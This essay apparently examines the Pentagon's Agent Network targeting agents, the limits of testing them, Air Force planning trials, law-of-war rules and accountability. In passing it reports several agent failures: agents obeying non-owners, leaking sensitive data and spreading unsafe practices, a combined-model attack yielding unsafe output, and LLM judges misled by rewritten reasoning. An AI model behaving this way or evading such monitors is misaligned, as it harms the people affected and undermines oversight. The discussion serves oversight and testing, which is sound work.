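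For now, the small number of missiles encourages careful use. Lockheed Martin can build only six or seven a year of the missile that the Army and Navy share, according to audit findings reported by DefenseScoop (2026). Actualno gives the price as about 15 million dollars each. But *U.S. Budget Unveils Hypersonic Goals, Blocks Transparency* (Liang, 2026) reports that the Army's budget plan foresees 4,500 intermediate-range hypersonic missiles by fiscal year 2031 for 10.1 billion dollars. That is about 2.2 million dollars each, so either the price must fall steeply or the Army must buy a cheaper design. Analysts now have weeks to examine a target for one of eight missiles. A commander with thousands of missiles could attack many more targets in a day, and the analysts might again have only minutes for each.

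## Agent Network: what tests can and cannot show before it is used

The Pentagon wants AI agents to speed up part of its staff work, which can take longer than a hypersonic missile's flight. In *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, a press release of 25 June 2026, the Department of War announces agents that "continuously scan defense intelligence and operational systems" and give commanders options "within seconds". The department promises that the agents will not select or strike targets on their own, and that the programme will undergo "rigorous testing, operational evaluation and oversight". No test results appear to be public. Air Force trials of similar software and a study of military testing methods give some idea of what such tests could show.

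### What the Pentagon has announced

The Department of War (2026), as the Pentagon now calls itself, set out its AI strategy in a memorandum of 9 January. Agent Network is the second of the strategy's seven "Pace-Setting Projects". Project leaders must demonstrate progress to two senior officials every month, and the first demonstrations were due in July, according to Forecast International's *The U.S. DoD's AI Acceleration Strategy* (2026). Air University's *War Department SWAT team removes barriers to efficient AI development* reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth also gave the department's AI office 30 days to define "AI deployment velocity metrics" for all seven projects. Measuring project leaders by speed gives them a reason to keep tests short. The Pentagon has also cut the staff of its independent test office, DOT&E.

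The AI office runs Agent Network with the US commands for the Pacific, Europe and Latin America. The programme builds on Palantir's command-and-control work, which also underlies Maven. A smaller company, Lumbra, supplies the orchestration technology. MeriTalk's *DOD Launches Agent Network for AI-Enabled Battle Management* reports that the first uses will be military decision-making and "predictive targeting". That term could mean forecasting where a known launcher will go next or which people may become a threat. The second meaning would be much closer to Lavender.

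Officials want units to share agents through a common network instead of building their own tools. Testers would have fewer products to examine, but a fault in a shared agent could affect all three commands on the same day.

Little is known about the programme's progress since June. No public report shows what Agent Network's July demonstration involved or whether any command uses the agents in operations. The office that leads the programme became the Super Intelligence Office on 13 November, according to The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon Renames CDAO the Super Intelligence Office* (2026). ExecutiveGov's *DOW CDAO Rebrands as Super Intelligence Office* notes that the office's existing programmes continue. Cameron Stanley, who heads the office, said it had "moved beyond experimental prototypes", but he was describing its work in general.

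The testing methods may also be unfinished. Potomac Officers Club's *Agent Network* quotes Robert Malpass, a deputy head of the office, as saying in April that its test team "has been working tirelessly on how to evaluate" the safety and reliability of work that involves AI. The team seems to have still been developing its methods two months before the announcement.

The promise about targets leaves the agents a good deal of influence. If an agent shows a commander three of 200 possible targets, it has ruled out the other 197 before the commander chooses.

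### An agent that nobody has to ask

An officer who asks Maven which launchers moved last night knows roughly what a good answer should contain. Agent Network's agents are supposed to search continuously without being asked a question. Such an agent chooses which sources to consult and decides what deserves a commander's attention, and if it keeps a memory, its choices can depend on what it recorded hours earlier.

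Scale AI advertises such a design in *Securing America's Decision Advantage* (Tadross and Jonker, 2026), which describes agents that automatically cue a better sensor when a low-quality one detects an anomaly. This saves an officer from watching dozens of screens, but the better sensor may miss something elsewhere while it examines the anomaly.

The absence of an alert is also hard to interpret. It may mean that nothing happened, that the agent did not check the relevant data, or that it checked and rated the event as unimportant. Suppose the agent scans 50,000 items a day, reports 20, and leaves out five that the commander needed. A reviewer who reads 500 of the discarded items at random has only about a 5 per cent chance of finding any of the five. Testers could instead plant 50 important items among the rest and count how many the agent reports. This would give a usable estimate of how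 often it misses important items, but only for the kinds of event the testers thought to plant.

Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* cites a more basic doubt from Vishal Sikka, a former chief technology officer of the software company SAP. A language model can carry out only a limited number of operations per token, so some tasks need more computation than it can perform, and it may then give a wrong answer rather than no answer. Sikka's argument applies to the model itself, but an agent can pass a difficult calculation, such as the best route for 30 aircraft, to an ordinary program if it has access to that program and recognises the need for it.

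Agents have also misbehaved in experiments in ordinary office settings. Washington Technology's *Startup debuts agentic AI assistant for war* describes a test by researchers from Harvard, MIT and elsewhere in which agents followed instructions from people who were not their owners, disclosed sensitive information and spread unsafe practices to other agents. The article is mainly about a company that sells an alternative to the large commercial models, but the company did not run this test. Fewer strangers would have access to agents on a classified network, but those agents would have more sensitive information to disclose.

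### The Air Force's planning trials

The closest public evidence on machine-made options comes from three US Air Force trials in 2025, called DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming). None tested Agent Network. After the first trial, the Air Force claimed that AI had made planning seven times faster without adding mistakes.

For the second trial, software teams had two weeks to build tools that could plan strikes on given targets with given aircraft and weapons. Major General Robert Claude said that human staff produced three plans in about 16 minutes, while AI tools produced ten in roughly eight seconds, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025). That is 400 times as many plans per minute. But he said the machine-made plans "weren't necessarily completely viable". The errors were subtle, such as choosing the wrong sensor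 for the weather, and a reviewer needs more expertise to spot them than to spot an absurd plan. Claude blamed the short development time and expected later tools to do better.

In the official account, *Air Force experiments with AI boosts battle management speed accuracy*, Henley (2025) reports that the machines produced 30 times more options than human-only teams, whereas ten plans against three is just over three times as many. The two officials were probably counting different things, perhaps a single task in one case and a whole session in the other.

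In the third trial, held in Las Vegas in September 2025, six companies and an Air Force team provided tools for American, Canadian and British personnel. Their tasks included planning an airstrike, rerouting aircraft from a damaged base and protecting a Navy vessel that was adrift. *Human-machine teaming in battle management* (Henley, 2026) reports that the tools produced plans in under a minute and that 97 per cent of the best tool's plans were viable and tactically valid. People took about 19 minutes, and 48 per cent of their plans met the same standard.

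Colonel John Ohlund, who directed the trial, later explained some of that gap in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026). The organisers had deliberately given people unfamiliar problems and little time to solve them. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. Everyone received about 20 pages of orders and weapons data, which the people often forgot or misremembered. The makers of the best tool, by contrast, had reformatted all the data and translated the text for it beforehand.

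Judging a group of tools by the best one is also risky, because some of its lead may be luck. In an invented example, six tools each produce 35 plans, and each plan has a 90 per cent chance of being viable. The chance that at least one tool scores 34 or more out of 35 (at least 97 per cent) is 54 per cent. The public accounts do not give the number of plans or the other tools' scores, so outsiders can't tell how much luck contributed.

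The 97 per cent result is also not evidence that developers had fixed the kind of error Claude described. The simulation could not fully model weather, so organisers added the effects of weather by hand, for example by announcing that an airfield had closed. Ohlund's team observed no hallucinations, but the tools worked from a short, fixed set of documents, which an agent that searches intelligence systems by itself would not have.

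Even if 97 per cent of plans would work, a set of ten has a 26 per cent chance of including at least one that would fail, assuming failures are independent. An officer who spends five minutes checking each plan would need 50 minutes for all ten, longer than the staff in the second trial took to write three. First Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, who took part in the third trial, described some of the machine's plans as "about 80% solutions" and a good starting point. Such plans could still save time as drafts, but they are more dangerous if a commander expects a finished plan within seconds and nobody has time to complete them.

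Ohlund said that none of the six companies' tools was ready for operational use. Generating options is one of 13 steps in the Air Force's model of planning.

### Eight assumptions behind a test result

Richard and colleagues begin their August 2026 study with the promise that Agent Network will be rigorously tested, and ask what testing could establish about such a system. They collected 240 testing practices from 26 documents, mostly by American, British and NATO organisations, and interviewed about a dozen experts. They then identified the assumptions about the system under test that each method relies on.

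Richard and colleagues divide the case for trusting a system into a claim, the evidence, and an argument that connects them. For the DASH tool, the claim might be that planners can rely on its options in a war, and the evidence is its score of 97 per cent. The argument would have to show that the war resembles the trial closely enough for the score to apply. They conclude that agents weaken mainly the argument, because even if the test is well run and the result accurate, the system in service may no longer behave as it did in the test.

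The table lists the eight assumptions they found, in their four groups.

| Group | What testers assume | What an agent does |
|---|---|---|
| Specifiability | They can sort possible behaviour into classes and test a few cases from each | Puts together new sequences of actions as it works |
| Specifiability | They can list the inputs in advance | Chooses its own sources |
| Specifiability | The connected systems and tools stay the same | Gains tools, data feeds and subagents after the test |
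| Stability | Repeated trials are independent samples of one process | Carries early differences and old memories into later steps |
| Stability | A result stays valid until somebody declares a change | Changes its behaviour as its memory grows, with no new software version |
| Stability | The objective stays fixed | Reorders its priorities as the situation changes |
| Composability | Tests of the parts help to predict the whole | Works from text that other agents write during the operation |
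| Supervisability | A person understands the system and has the time and authority to step in | Acts quickly, on many tasks, in ways that change |

In one of the study's examples, an agent proposes moving two units. One is a maintenance unit that would go from one support area to another. The other is protecting the main attack, and the agent would remove it an hour before the attack begins. Testers usually save time by treating similar cases as equivalent and trying only one of them. Here, a tester who classed both moves as "unit reassignment" might try only the maintenance move and approve the agent, even though the two moves have very different consequences.

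Successful trials can be weaker evidence of an agent's reliability if they are not independent. If an agent completes 300 independent trials without a failure, testers can say with 95 per cent confidence that its failure rate is below 1 per cent. But suppose the trials come in ten groups of 30, and every trial in a group starts from the same memory. In the extreme case, all 30 succeed or fail together, so the testers have only ten independent results. They can then rule out only failure rates above about 26 per cent with the same confidence, although they could still truthfully report 300 successful trials.

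An agent whose objectives can change may move reconnaissance to the top of its list because new intelligence has arrived or because it has misread the commander's orders. The new list can look the same in both cases, so a tester has to examine how the agent arrived at it.

For composability, the study cites an experiment in which an attacker combined two language models. Each complied with less than 3 per cent of the harmful requests when attacked alone, but together they produced unsafe output 43 per cent of the time. The attacker chose the combination to cause harm, so the figure is not an estimate for a command system. The experiment does show that testing each model separately can miss what they do together.

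The study lists supervisability as a problem but does not assess any remedies, because that would require experiments with human operators. This is a large gap because Agent Network's main safeguard is a person's decision, and automation bias can weaken that safeguard.

Richard and colleagues inferred the weaknesses from descriptions of agents and testing methods, not from their own experiments. They acknowledge that classified programmes may have solved some of these problems. Public documents also leave out much of what experienced testers do. The study therefore offers good questions to ask about Agent Network, but it can't show that the Pentagon hasn't answered them.

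### A system that grades its own picture

In one of the study's scenarios, an agent maintains a shared map for a group of warships. It can query radar, aircraft, submarines' acoustic sensors and allied reports, and it decides which to consult by estimating where the map has gaps. The map's completeness therefore depends partly on that estimate.

Suppose there are 20 vessels in the area. The agent has located 16 and has signs of two more, so it rates the map as 16/18, or 89 per cent, complete. The true figure is 16/20, or 80 per cent. If the agent had missed the signs of those two vessels, it would have rated the map as 100 per cent complete, so detecting less can produce a higher rating. The agent also sends no sensor to look for a vessel it has no sign of, so the mistake can last for hours.

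In an exercise, the organisers know where all 20 vessels are, so they can check the grade the agent gives its own map and measure how much it tends to overrate the map. Commanders at war cannot make this check because they do not know where all the enemy's ships are. They can adjust the agent's grades by the amount measured in the exercise, but that correction may not hold against an enemy who hides ships in ways the organisers did not try.

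A second difficulty is finding the cause of an error. Suppose testers want to measure the effect of jamming. Without jamming, the agent relies on radar and finds 18 of the 20 vessels. With jamming, it switches to allied reports and finds 12. The jamming changed both the radar's performance and the agent's choice of sources, so the testers cannot attribute all six additional misses to the weaker radar. They could repeat the trial and make the agent keep using the jammed radar. If it then found 15, the weaker radar would account for three of the additional misses and the switch to allied reports for the other three.

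Such extra trials soon become too many to run. Ten sources can be combined in 1,023 ways, even before testers vary the weather or the enemy's tactics. A complete record of which sources the agent consulted in each run would help, because analysts could compare the runs afterwards. According to Richard and colleagues, that comparison can show which sources are associated with bad results but does not prove what caused them.

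### What the relieving officer inherits

The study's second difficulty arises when the watch changes and another officer takes over the same map. She receives the agent's earlier observations together with the conclusions it drew from them, and nothing on the map shows which are which.

In a hypothetical case, radar detects a fishing boat at 02:00, heading north at 10 knots, and then loses it. The agent keeps moving the boat's symbol north at the same speed. Because boats from the same port supplied an enemy patrol last week, it also labels this one "probable supply vessel". When the new officer arrives at 04:00, the symbol is 20 nautical miles from the last sighting. If the boat turned round just after the radar lost it, the symbol is 40 nautical miles from the boat. An outgoing officer might have mentioned that the radar lost the boat two hours ago. The new officer sees a labelled vessel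 in a definite place, although no sensor has confirmed the label or the place since 02:00.

Testers may have approved this agent when its memory was empty. Its software still has the version number that was tested, so under current practice nothing prompts anyone to test it again, even though a week of stored conclusions now influences what it does. The navy could clear the memory at every change of watch, but then the new officer would lose the continuity the navy bought the system to provide.

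The study describes a direct test of the memory's effect, in which testers keep the task and tools the same and change only what the agent remembers. They could give it a false label for the fishing boat, run the task, and compare the result with a run that starts from an empty memory. If the agent recommends following the boat only when the false label is present, the label is the cause. Tracing the same fault in service requires the agent to have recorded each item's provenance when it stored the item. Richard and colleagues note that systems rarely do this.

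A correction also has to reach everything that depends on the mistake. If a helicopter crew finds that the boat carries only fish, somebody must change the label, the summary that repeated it and the order that sent a patrol after the boat. An agent can keep both the old and the corrected version and later use the wrong one. A paper from Cornell University, described by Washington Technology, warns of an "illusion of control" because people may not see how an agent has handled a correction. Testers can correct one item and measure how long the old version continues to affect the agent's recommendations.

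### What testers can still show

Richard and colleagues think that testers can still support narrower claims if the methods mature. Many of these methods come from recent preprints, and nobody has validated them in command and control.

Testers can show that an agent does a particular job under stated conditions. They might approve it to track merchant ships in one strait from four named sources. Developers of self-driving cars already define the roads, weather and speeds for which they test a vehicle. Military conditions are harder to list because an enemy will look for ones the testers left out. Agent Network would also need many such approvals, since good results with ships in the Pacific are little evidence that an agent will do well with vehicles in European forests.

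A record of an agent's steps can reveal faults that its final answer hides. For example, an agent may recommend the right warehouse without having searched the no-strike list, and a tester would notice this only by reading the record. Reading thousands of records takes a long time, so developers use language models as judges. But the study cites a benchmark in which no such judge did well on every type of task. In another experiment, researchers rewrote an agent's stated reasoning without changing its actions, and the judges' rate of false positives rose by up to 90 per cent. Such judges can help sort records for human review, but they are too easily misled to be a good basis for certifying an agent.

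Engineers can also enforce some limits with a separate program, outside the language model, that checks each action before it takes effect and blocks any that breaks a rule. Such a program could enforce the promise that Agent Network does not strike targets by itself, by rejecting any weapon order that lacks an officer's approval. Testers could then make thousands of attempts to get an unapproved order through. The promise that the agents do not select targets is much harder to enforce, because an agent can influence the selection by ranking one target first or leaving another out, rather than through a single order that the program can block.

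The fourth claim is about how much results vary between runs. Testers measure this by repeating the same task many times with the same model, tools and starting memory. If 70 of 100 runs recommend a northern route and 30 a southern one, a commander who sees only one run should know that another might have given different advice. The measurement also helps testers judge new designs. According to research that the study cites, the effects claimed for seven of ten recent designs for coordinating agents were smaller than the normal difference between runs.

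### Results that expire

An agent's memory and tools keep changing in service, so Richard and colleagues want some testing to continue during use. One method keeps a frozen copy of the approved system and regularly gives it a sample of the live inputs. If the copy rates a ship as harmless and the agent in service rates it as a threat, staff know something the agent has accumulated caused the difference. Staff still have to find out which is right, because the newer memory may contain a real discovery. Richard and colleagues also propose that every approval should have conditions under which it expires and an owner responsible for the remaining uncertainty.

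Army Cyber Command has been building agents for work on Army networks since April 2026. MeriTalk's *Army Cyber Command Expands Use of AI Agents on Its Networks* (2026) reports that people check the agents' work daily, retrain them when necessary and gradually let them do more alone. This staged approach is sensible where mistakes soon become visible, as when an agent wrongly disconnects a computer and its user complains. Targeting errors can stay hidden, so a long period without complaints would be much weaker evidence that Agent Network is reliable.

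The number of agents could also overwhelm the people who check them. Personnel created more than 100,000 agents within five weeks of getting a tool to build them on the Pentagon's general AI platform, according to an unnamed source cited by Potomac Officers Club. These agents are separate from Agent Network and do tasks such as drafting reports and analysing images. Reviewing each for one hour a month would take about 625 full-time staff. An intelligence security official told Defense One that tracking how every agent performs is a major challenge, and the outlet reported that governing them all will be nearly impossible.

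A few dozen agents shared on a common network would be easier to check than 100,000 private ones, as long as the list stays short. Each new agent changes the system that earlier tests covered, so the study recommends reopening the approval of the whole system whenever one is added. If a command adds one agent a week and a full review takes a month, the approval will always be out of date. The command must then add agents more slowly, shorten the review, or let commanders use options from an untested combination of agents.

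## Rules that require human judgment, and whether they reach information agents

Most rules on autonomous weapons cover only systems that can attack without a person's decision, so a commander who acts on options from an untested group of agents might not violate any of them. The law of war also applies, but it binds the people who plan and order an attack, not the software that informs them.

| Rule | Legal force | Does it reach software that only informs? |
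|---|---|---|
| Pentagon Directive 3000.09 | Binding within the department | Only as part of a weapon system |
| Distinction, proportionality and precautions | Binding on all sides in a war | Through the people who use the software |
| Legal review of new weapons | Binding on members of a 1977 treaty; Pentagon policy in the United States | Disputed |
| United Nations rolling text | Draft | Not if a person decides on each attack |
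| REAIM guidance | Voluntary | Yes |

### Directive 3000.09

The Pentagon first issued Directive 3000.09 in 2012 and revised it in January 2023. It requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Senior officials must also approve most autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding. Michael Horowitz, who ran the Pentagon's Emerging Capabilities Policy Office at the time and co-wrote the paper on the aircraft-identification experiment, told reporters that the directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system", according to Breaking Defense.

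The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* governs autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon systems (Garamone, 2023, *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive*). Its definition of a semi-autonomous weapon includes systems that identify possible targets, point them out to an operator and rank the ones already selected, as long as the operator decides which to attack. Information agents do much the same work. If the software belongs to a missile battery, the directive covers it. If it runs in a headquarters and sends its list of targets to people who command many different weapons, the Pentagon can treat it as an intelligence system outside the directive, although a mistake in the list would be just as dangerous.

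The directive's purpose would fit an information agent well. The Federation of American Scientists noted in 2012 that the directive aims to reduce failures that lead to unintended attacks. The listed causes of such failures include human error, faulty code, poor communications and enemy infiltration, any of which could also corrupt an agent's map.

CSIS proposes treating the whole kill chain as a weapon system. That would close the gap, but reviewers would have to approve many programs as one weapon, and some of those programs change every week. Just Security prefers tighter definitions to an overhaul and warns that people routinely confuse terms such as "semi-autonomous weapons systems" and "agentic warfare".

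The presidential memorandum of June 2026 required the Pentagon to update its autonomous weapons directive by 3 September and to review it every year after that. The Pentagon does not appear to have published the update. A week after the memorandum, Senator Gallego (2026) wrote to Hegseth, worried that a quick revision could shorten testing or limit the human judgment of commanders and operators. He also asked how the new version would prevent the risks of using targeting recommendations from decision-support systems, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). Decision-support systems fall outside the directive's traditional subject.

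The defence authorization act for fiscal year 2024 requires the Pentagon to notify the defence committees within 30 days of changing the directive. The following year's act requires regular reports through 2029 on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. The Pentagon could comply with both requirements without telling Congress anything about a program that nominates targets for people to approve. A Senate panel approved further rules in 2026, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, but a committee vote does not make them law.

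### What the law of war requires of the people who attack

Three duties matter most when people choose targets. *Distinction* means they may attack only fighters and military objectives. A building is a military objective if its nature, location, purpose or use makes an effective contribution to military action and attacking it offers a definite military advantage. *Proportionality* forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. *Precaution* requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify the target, to choose means that limit civilian harm, and to call off the attack if the target turns out to be civilian.

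The 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions sets out these duties. The United States, Israel and Iran have not ratified it, but the basic duties bind them as customary law. The duties still apply to a commander who followed a computer's advice.

The duties depend on facts, though, and an agent may supply most of them. For example, it might report that a strike on a warehouse would kill three civilians on average. That could mean that three guards live there, or that there is a 90 per cent chance the building is empty and a 10 per cent chance that 30 people are sheltering inside. In the second case, the duty to verify is especially important because another drone pass could show whether anyone is inside. A commander who sees only the average has no reason to order that pass.

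Lawyers generally judge a commander by the information reasonably available at the time, not by what came out later. This is fair to a commander fooled by a good decoy. But when an agent selects the information, an attack can look more reasonable the more contrary evidence the agent leaves out. The duty to verify limits this effect, because an officer who had the two minutes needed to open the original image but didn't will find it hard to claim that he did everything feasible.

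Better software can make the duty stricter. If an agent can compare a target with the no-strike list and last week's imagery in seconds, a commander has little excuse for skipping that check. Such checks are also the best argument for AI decision support as a way to protect civilians. The ICRC warns against relying too much on these tools but has acknowledged that they could help people reduce the risk to civilians by collecting and analysing information faster and more widely. Whether they do depends on whether commanders use them to look for civilian sites, such as schools, or only to find more targets.

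### Is an information agent a new "means of warfare"?

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires member states to determine whether international law would forbid the use of a new "weapon, means or method of warfare" in some or all circumstances. The United States reviews its weapons under Pentagon policy. Lawyers reviewing a new missile can study its accuracy and the effects of its warhead.

The treaty's wording covers more than weapons, so there is a good case for reviewing some information agents. A program that decides which 100 houses an air force considers bombing affects civilians more than a new fuse does. But maps, telephones and spreadsheets also inform attacks, and no legal office could review them all. A workable limit would be to review only software that nominates targets or estimates civilian harm, since officers use both outputs directly when deciding on an attack. Like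 testing, the review would have to continue after purchase.

Whether a system is labelled a weapon can affect how much legal review it gets, as a recent American memo shows. On 28 September 2026 Hegseth ordered lawyers to finish their reviews of counter-drone weapons within ten days of receiving the necessary information. Systems that are not weapons, such as passive sensors, will not face extensive review, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. He later issued a corrected copy (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*). The memo concerns only counter-drone equipment. A light review makes sense for a microphone that listens for propellers, but less so when software turns the microphone's signal into the only reason to fire.

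### The United Nations draft and REAIM

A group of government experts in Geneva has spent years negotiating rules for lethal autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. Davidovic quotes the 18 December 2025 version of the group's working draft, known as the rolling text, which calls for "context-appropriate human judgment and control" so that the use and effects of these weapons comply with international law, including the three duties. The group decides by consensus, so a single government can block a text. It was due to report to the treaty's review conference in November 2026.

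Recent versions of the draft describe an autonomous weapon as an integrated combination of weapons and other technology that can identify or select a target and attack it without human intervention. An agent that sends coordinates straight to a drone could count as "other technology". A system in which an officer approves each target probably does not fit the description, even if she approves one every 20 seconds. Governments are left to argue about how much judgment "context-appropriate" requires in each situation.

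REAIM, short for Responsible AI in the Military Domain, is a series of international summits that began in The Hague in 2023. Its expert commission published a guidance report in 2025 that covers AI systems from design to use. According to Davidovic, the report warns of a "potential erosion of human judgment in decisions around the use of force" and insists that people remain able to make moral judgments and answer for them. This language clearly covers agents that only provide information. But the report is advice and does not legally bind governments.

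### Davidovic's argument

Davidovic's objection would remain even if every rule covered information agents. She argues that an LLM-based agent used for data fusion can make human judgment ineffectual although a person still signs the order. Her argument has four steps:

1. Data fusion and intelligence analysis largely determine which target a force strikes.
2. When an LLM-based agent does this work, it takes over initiative and interpretation from people.
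3. Human judgment meets the requirement only if it helps to explain and justify the outcome.
4. An officer's approval of what the agent selected does not do this, so it does not meet the requirement.

The first step is most convincing when the evidence is ambiguous. If three sensors show a column of tanks in an empty desert, almost any staff would nominate it as a target, and the method of combining the data matters little. But if a truck might belong to an army or a family, the choice and weighting of sources can determine whether it is nominated. According to Davidovic, the agent also processes the commander's intentions, since it breaks an order into smaller goals and reprioritizes them as the situation changes.

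*Initiative*, in the second step, means that the agent decides when it has enough evidence and when to ask a person. In one of Davidovic's examples, an agent remembers that tree shade once changed the apparent colour of an enemy vehicle, so it may accept a lower confidence level this time, or task another sensor, without consulting anyone. *Interpretation* also covers rules. Even if engineers write a rule about when to ask an officer, she expects the language model to interpret it.

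Whether a language model can affect how a rule is applied depends on the system's design. A separate program can hold back every nomination below 80 per cent confidence without the model having to interpret the rule, and Davidovic recommends control components of this kind. But if the model also produces the confidence figure, a doubtful target can still pass if the model rates it at 81 per cent.

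The third step sets a deliberately low standard. Davidovic asks what people would mention first if asked why a strike happened. Showing that the strike needed an officer's signature is not enough. She chose this standard because people want human judgment for several reasons, including safety, responsibility, human dignity and stable institutions, and she thinks a signature alone serves none of them.

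This standard seems too demanding for judging safety. If an agent nominates ten targets and an officer correctly rejects one, her judgment may explain little about why the other nine strikes go ahead, but it fully explains why the tenth does not. The people at the tenth target benefit from her review even if it fails Davidovic's test. The test is better suited to judging responsibility, since it seems unfair to blame an officer for not knowing facts she had no way to discover.

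Her argument also applies the United Nations phrase to systems that the draft may not cover. She can reply that the requirement has the same purpose in both cases. That is a good reason to extend the rule, but it does not show that a government using such an agent already violates it.

### The prosecutor and the missing alibi

Davidovic draws a comparison with a prosecutor who charges an innocent man in good faith because a police officer left out a video that supports the man's alibi. The evidence that does reach the prosecutor is real. Someone resembling the accused was near the murder scene, and the accused owns the right type of gun.

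Courts have dealt with this problem before while still letting the police investigate. In the United States, prosecutors must disclose important evidence that favours the accused, even if only the police know about it. A defence lawyer can also look for an alibi, but nobody looks for comparable evidence on behalf of the people in a building on a target list.

An army could copy some of this by requiring a separate search for evidence against each nomination, such as signs of civilian use or a sensor that detected nothing, and showing the result beside the case for attack. The second search would need its own sources and instructions, or it would probably miss the same things as the first. If another agent did the searching, this would not fully satisfy Davidovic, but it would still give the officer a chance to find evidence that clears the target.

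### Could people exercise their judgment at another stage?

One defense of these agents is that people already exercise judgment when they design and test them. Davidovic accepts that a person need not decide at every step, and that policy talks increasingly count decisions made before deployment. But she argues that an agent that sets its own sub-goals and draws on a changing memory can end up too far from what its developers or commander intended. She admits that how far is "too far" remains one of the most important open questions. Her argument is persuasive for an agent with a broad order and a month of memories, but weaker for one that tracks merchant ships from four named sources and starts each day with an empty memory, because its designers' choices would explain much of what it does.

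Davidovic takes seriously the objection that people could supervise the agent live. She doubts that they can follow its work in real time, so another AI tool would have to watch the agent while a human supervised that tool. The supervisor would then judge whether the software was performing as expected. Judging whether a particular truck was a lawful target would be a different task and might require different training. She notes that some researchers are comfortable with this arrangement.

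The volume of work partly supports her argument. If an agent takes 400 steps for each of 50 nominations a day, an analyst who spent five seconds on each step would need almost 28 hours to read them all. Examining only the final evidence, at ten minutes per nomination, would take a little over eight hours, which one analyst could manage on a long shift. But that analyst would not see the targets and sources the agent had discarded.

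The most familiar defence is that an officer makes the final decision. Davidovic answers it with the example of the prosecutor. But if the officer opens the original video, sees children and stops the attack, his judgment explains the outcome, even though the agent chose which video to send.

### Human staffs also filter

Commanders relied on information selected by others long before they had agents. A junior analyst discards a report, a section chief shortens the rest, and the general sees one page. People chose the wrong building in Belgrade in 1999, when the United States bombed the Chinese embassy, and no language model was involved. If a commander's judgment is meaningless whenever someone else has selected the facts, it was already meaningless before agents were introduced.

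Davidovic's argument survives this objection because she asks for human judgment in the part of the kill chain that determines the outcome, and a human staff provides that judgment. Investigators can ask the section chief why he dropped a report, and a court-martial can punish him if he hid it. An agent asked the same question may give a plausible reason that had no effect on its choice, and nobody can punish the agent.

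The objection does show that human filtering is not necessarily safer. People get tired, protect their careers and forget what they read last week. If an army tested an agent and its existing staff on the same cases, and the agent missed fewer schools, that would be a strong reason to use it in some role, but it would not settle who should answer for the schools it missed. Reducing errors and keeping someone accountable for them can conflict, and a rule that only requires "human judgment" does not specify which takes priority.

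Davidovic wants governments to stop treating human judgment as the main safeguard where it can't be effective, to develop better tests and technical limits, and to base how far human judgment may be from the outcome on what they want that judgment to achieve. She does not conclude that they should put a person back into every step, and she rejects a ban on LLM-based agents for data fusion and intelligence analysis as unrealistic. M. L. Cummings goes further in a position paper that Davidovic cites, *Prohibiting Generative AI in any Form of Weapon Control* (2025).

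Davidovic concludes that these agents cannot be used justifiably in lethal settings for the foreseeable future, which is in some tension with her proposals for living with them. She is right that a ban would be hard to agree on, but a single government could still keep LLM-based agents out of target nomination and use them for supply reports or translation, where a mistake is easier to correct.

### Who can check what the software did

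*The Business of Military AI* (Toh and Ayoub, 2026), a study for the Brennan Center for Justice, finds that the Pentagon often hides from Congress and the public which AI systems it is adopting, how well they work and whether their use follows the law of war. The military's AI inventories are secret. The study also reports that the Pentagon has sharply reduced its efforts to test major weapons and assess the risk to civilians. In May 2025 Hegseth ordered the Pentagon's test office, DOT&E, to shrink to 30 civilians, 15 military staff and one senior leader.

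For a report published on 14 October 2026, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, surveyed ten officials who each worked on a different AI tool or weapon. The projects included tools that identify targets, process surveillance and support tactical decisions. Six officials had identified risks in operational use, and three did not know whether anyone would continue to monitor their project after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Four said their requirements did not match the Pentagon's six principles for responsible AI.

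Some of the ten projects were at an early stage, and ten out of more than 300 are too few to give reliable percentages. The principles apply to information agents, which Directive 3000.09 often doesn't cover. But they come from a 2021 memo, and Alissa Czyz, who directed the GAO review, pointed out that a memo is weaker than a department instruction. The division that teaches staff about the principles had filled three of its ten posts by February, leaving about one person for every 100 projects.

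A good audit log would let investigators reconstruct a decision without relying on anyone's recollection. It would record the sources the agent consulted and rejected, the age of each observation, the versions of the model and its instructions, any changes to the agent's memory, what the officer saw on the screen, and how long she looked at it. The last two items matter because her approval is weak evidence of judgment if she saw only one line for four seconds.

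The Pentagon already requires part of this for software development. Under a September 2026 instruction, teams must record the models, versions and important datasets they use to generate or test code. They must treat AI-written code as unverified, and people must approve AI-written changes to safety-critical functions, MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* reports. These rules concern code, but a commander could reasonably want the same requirements for a target nomination.

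An investigator would need to learn from the company how it trained the model and from the military what officers asked it, because even a complete log may not put all the evidence in one place. Toh and Ayoub doubt that the Pentagon always has access to the companies' proprietary data, which it would need to examine a system properly. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic has no direct view of how the Pentagon uses Claude and cannot see the risk scores that the military's version records for the requests it receives.

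### When four people contributed to one wrong strike

Suppose an agent nominates a warehouse as a target, but the building is now a clinic. The developer knew that the model often misread buildings in winter images and did not tell the army. The agency that owns the database has not looked at the site for six years. An analyst accepts the nomination without opening the image, and a commander approves the strike based on a summary.

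Under international law, the state is responsible for what its armed forces do, even if no single person committed a crime. Criminal responsibility is much narrower, because a war-crimes prosecutor normally has to prove intent or knowledge, though some courts accept recklessness. In the clinic case, all four people might truthfully say they believed the building was military. Commanders can also be guilty if they fail to prevent crimes by their subordinates, but that rule assumes a subordinate committed a crime, which software cannot do.

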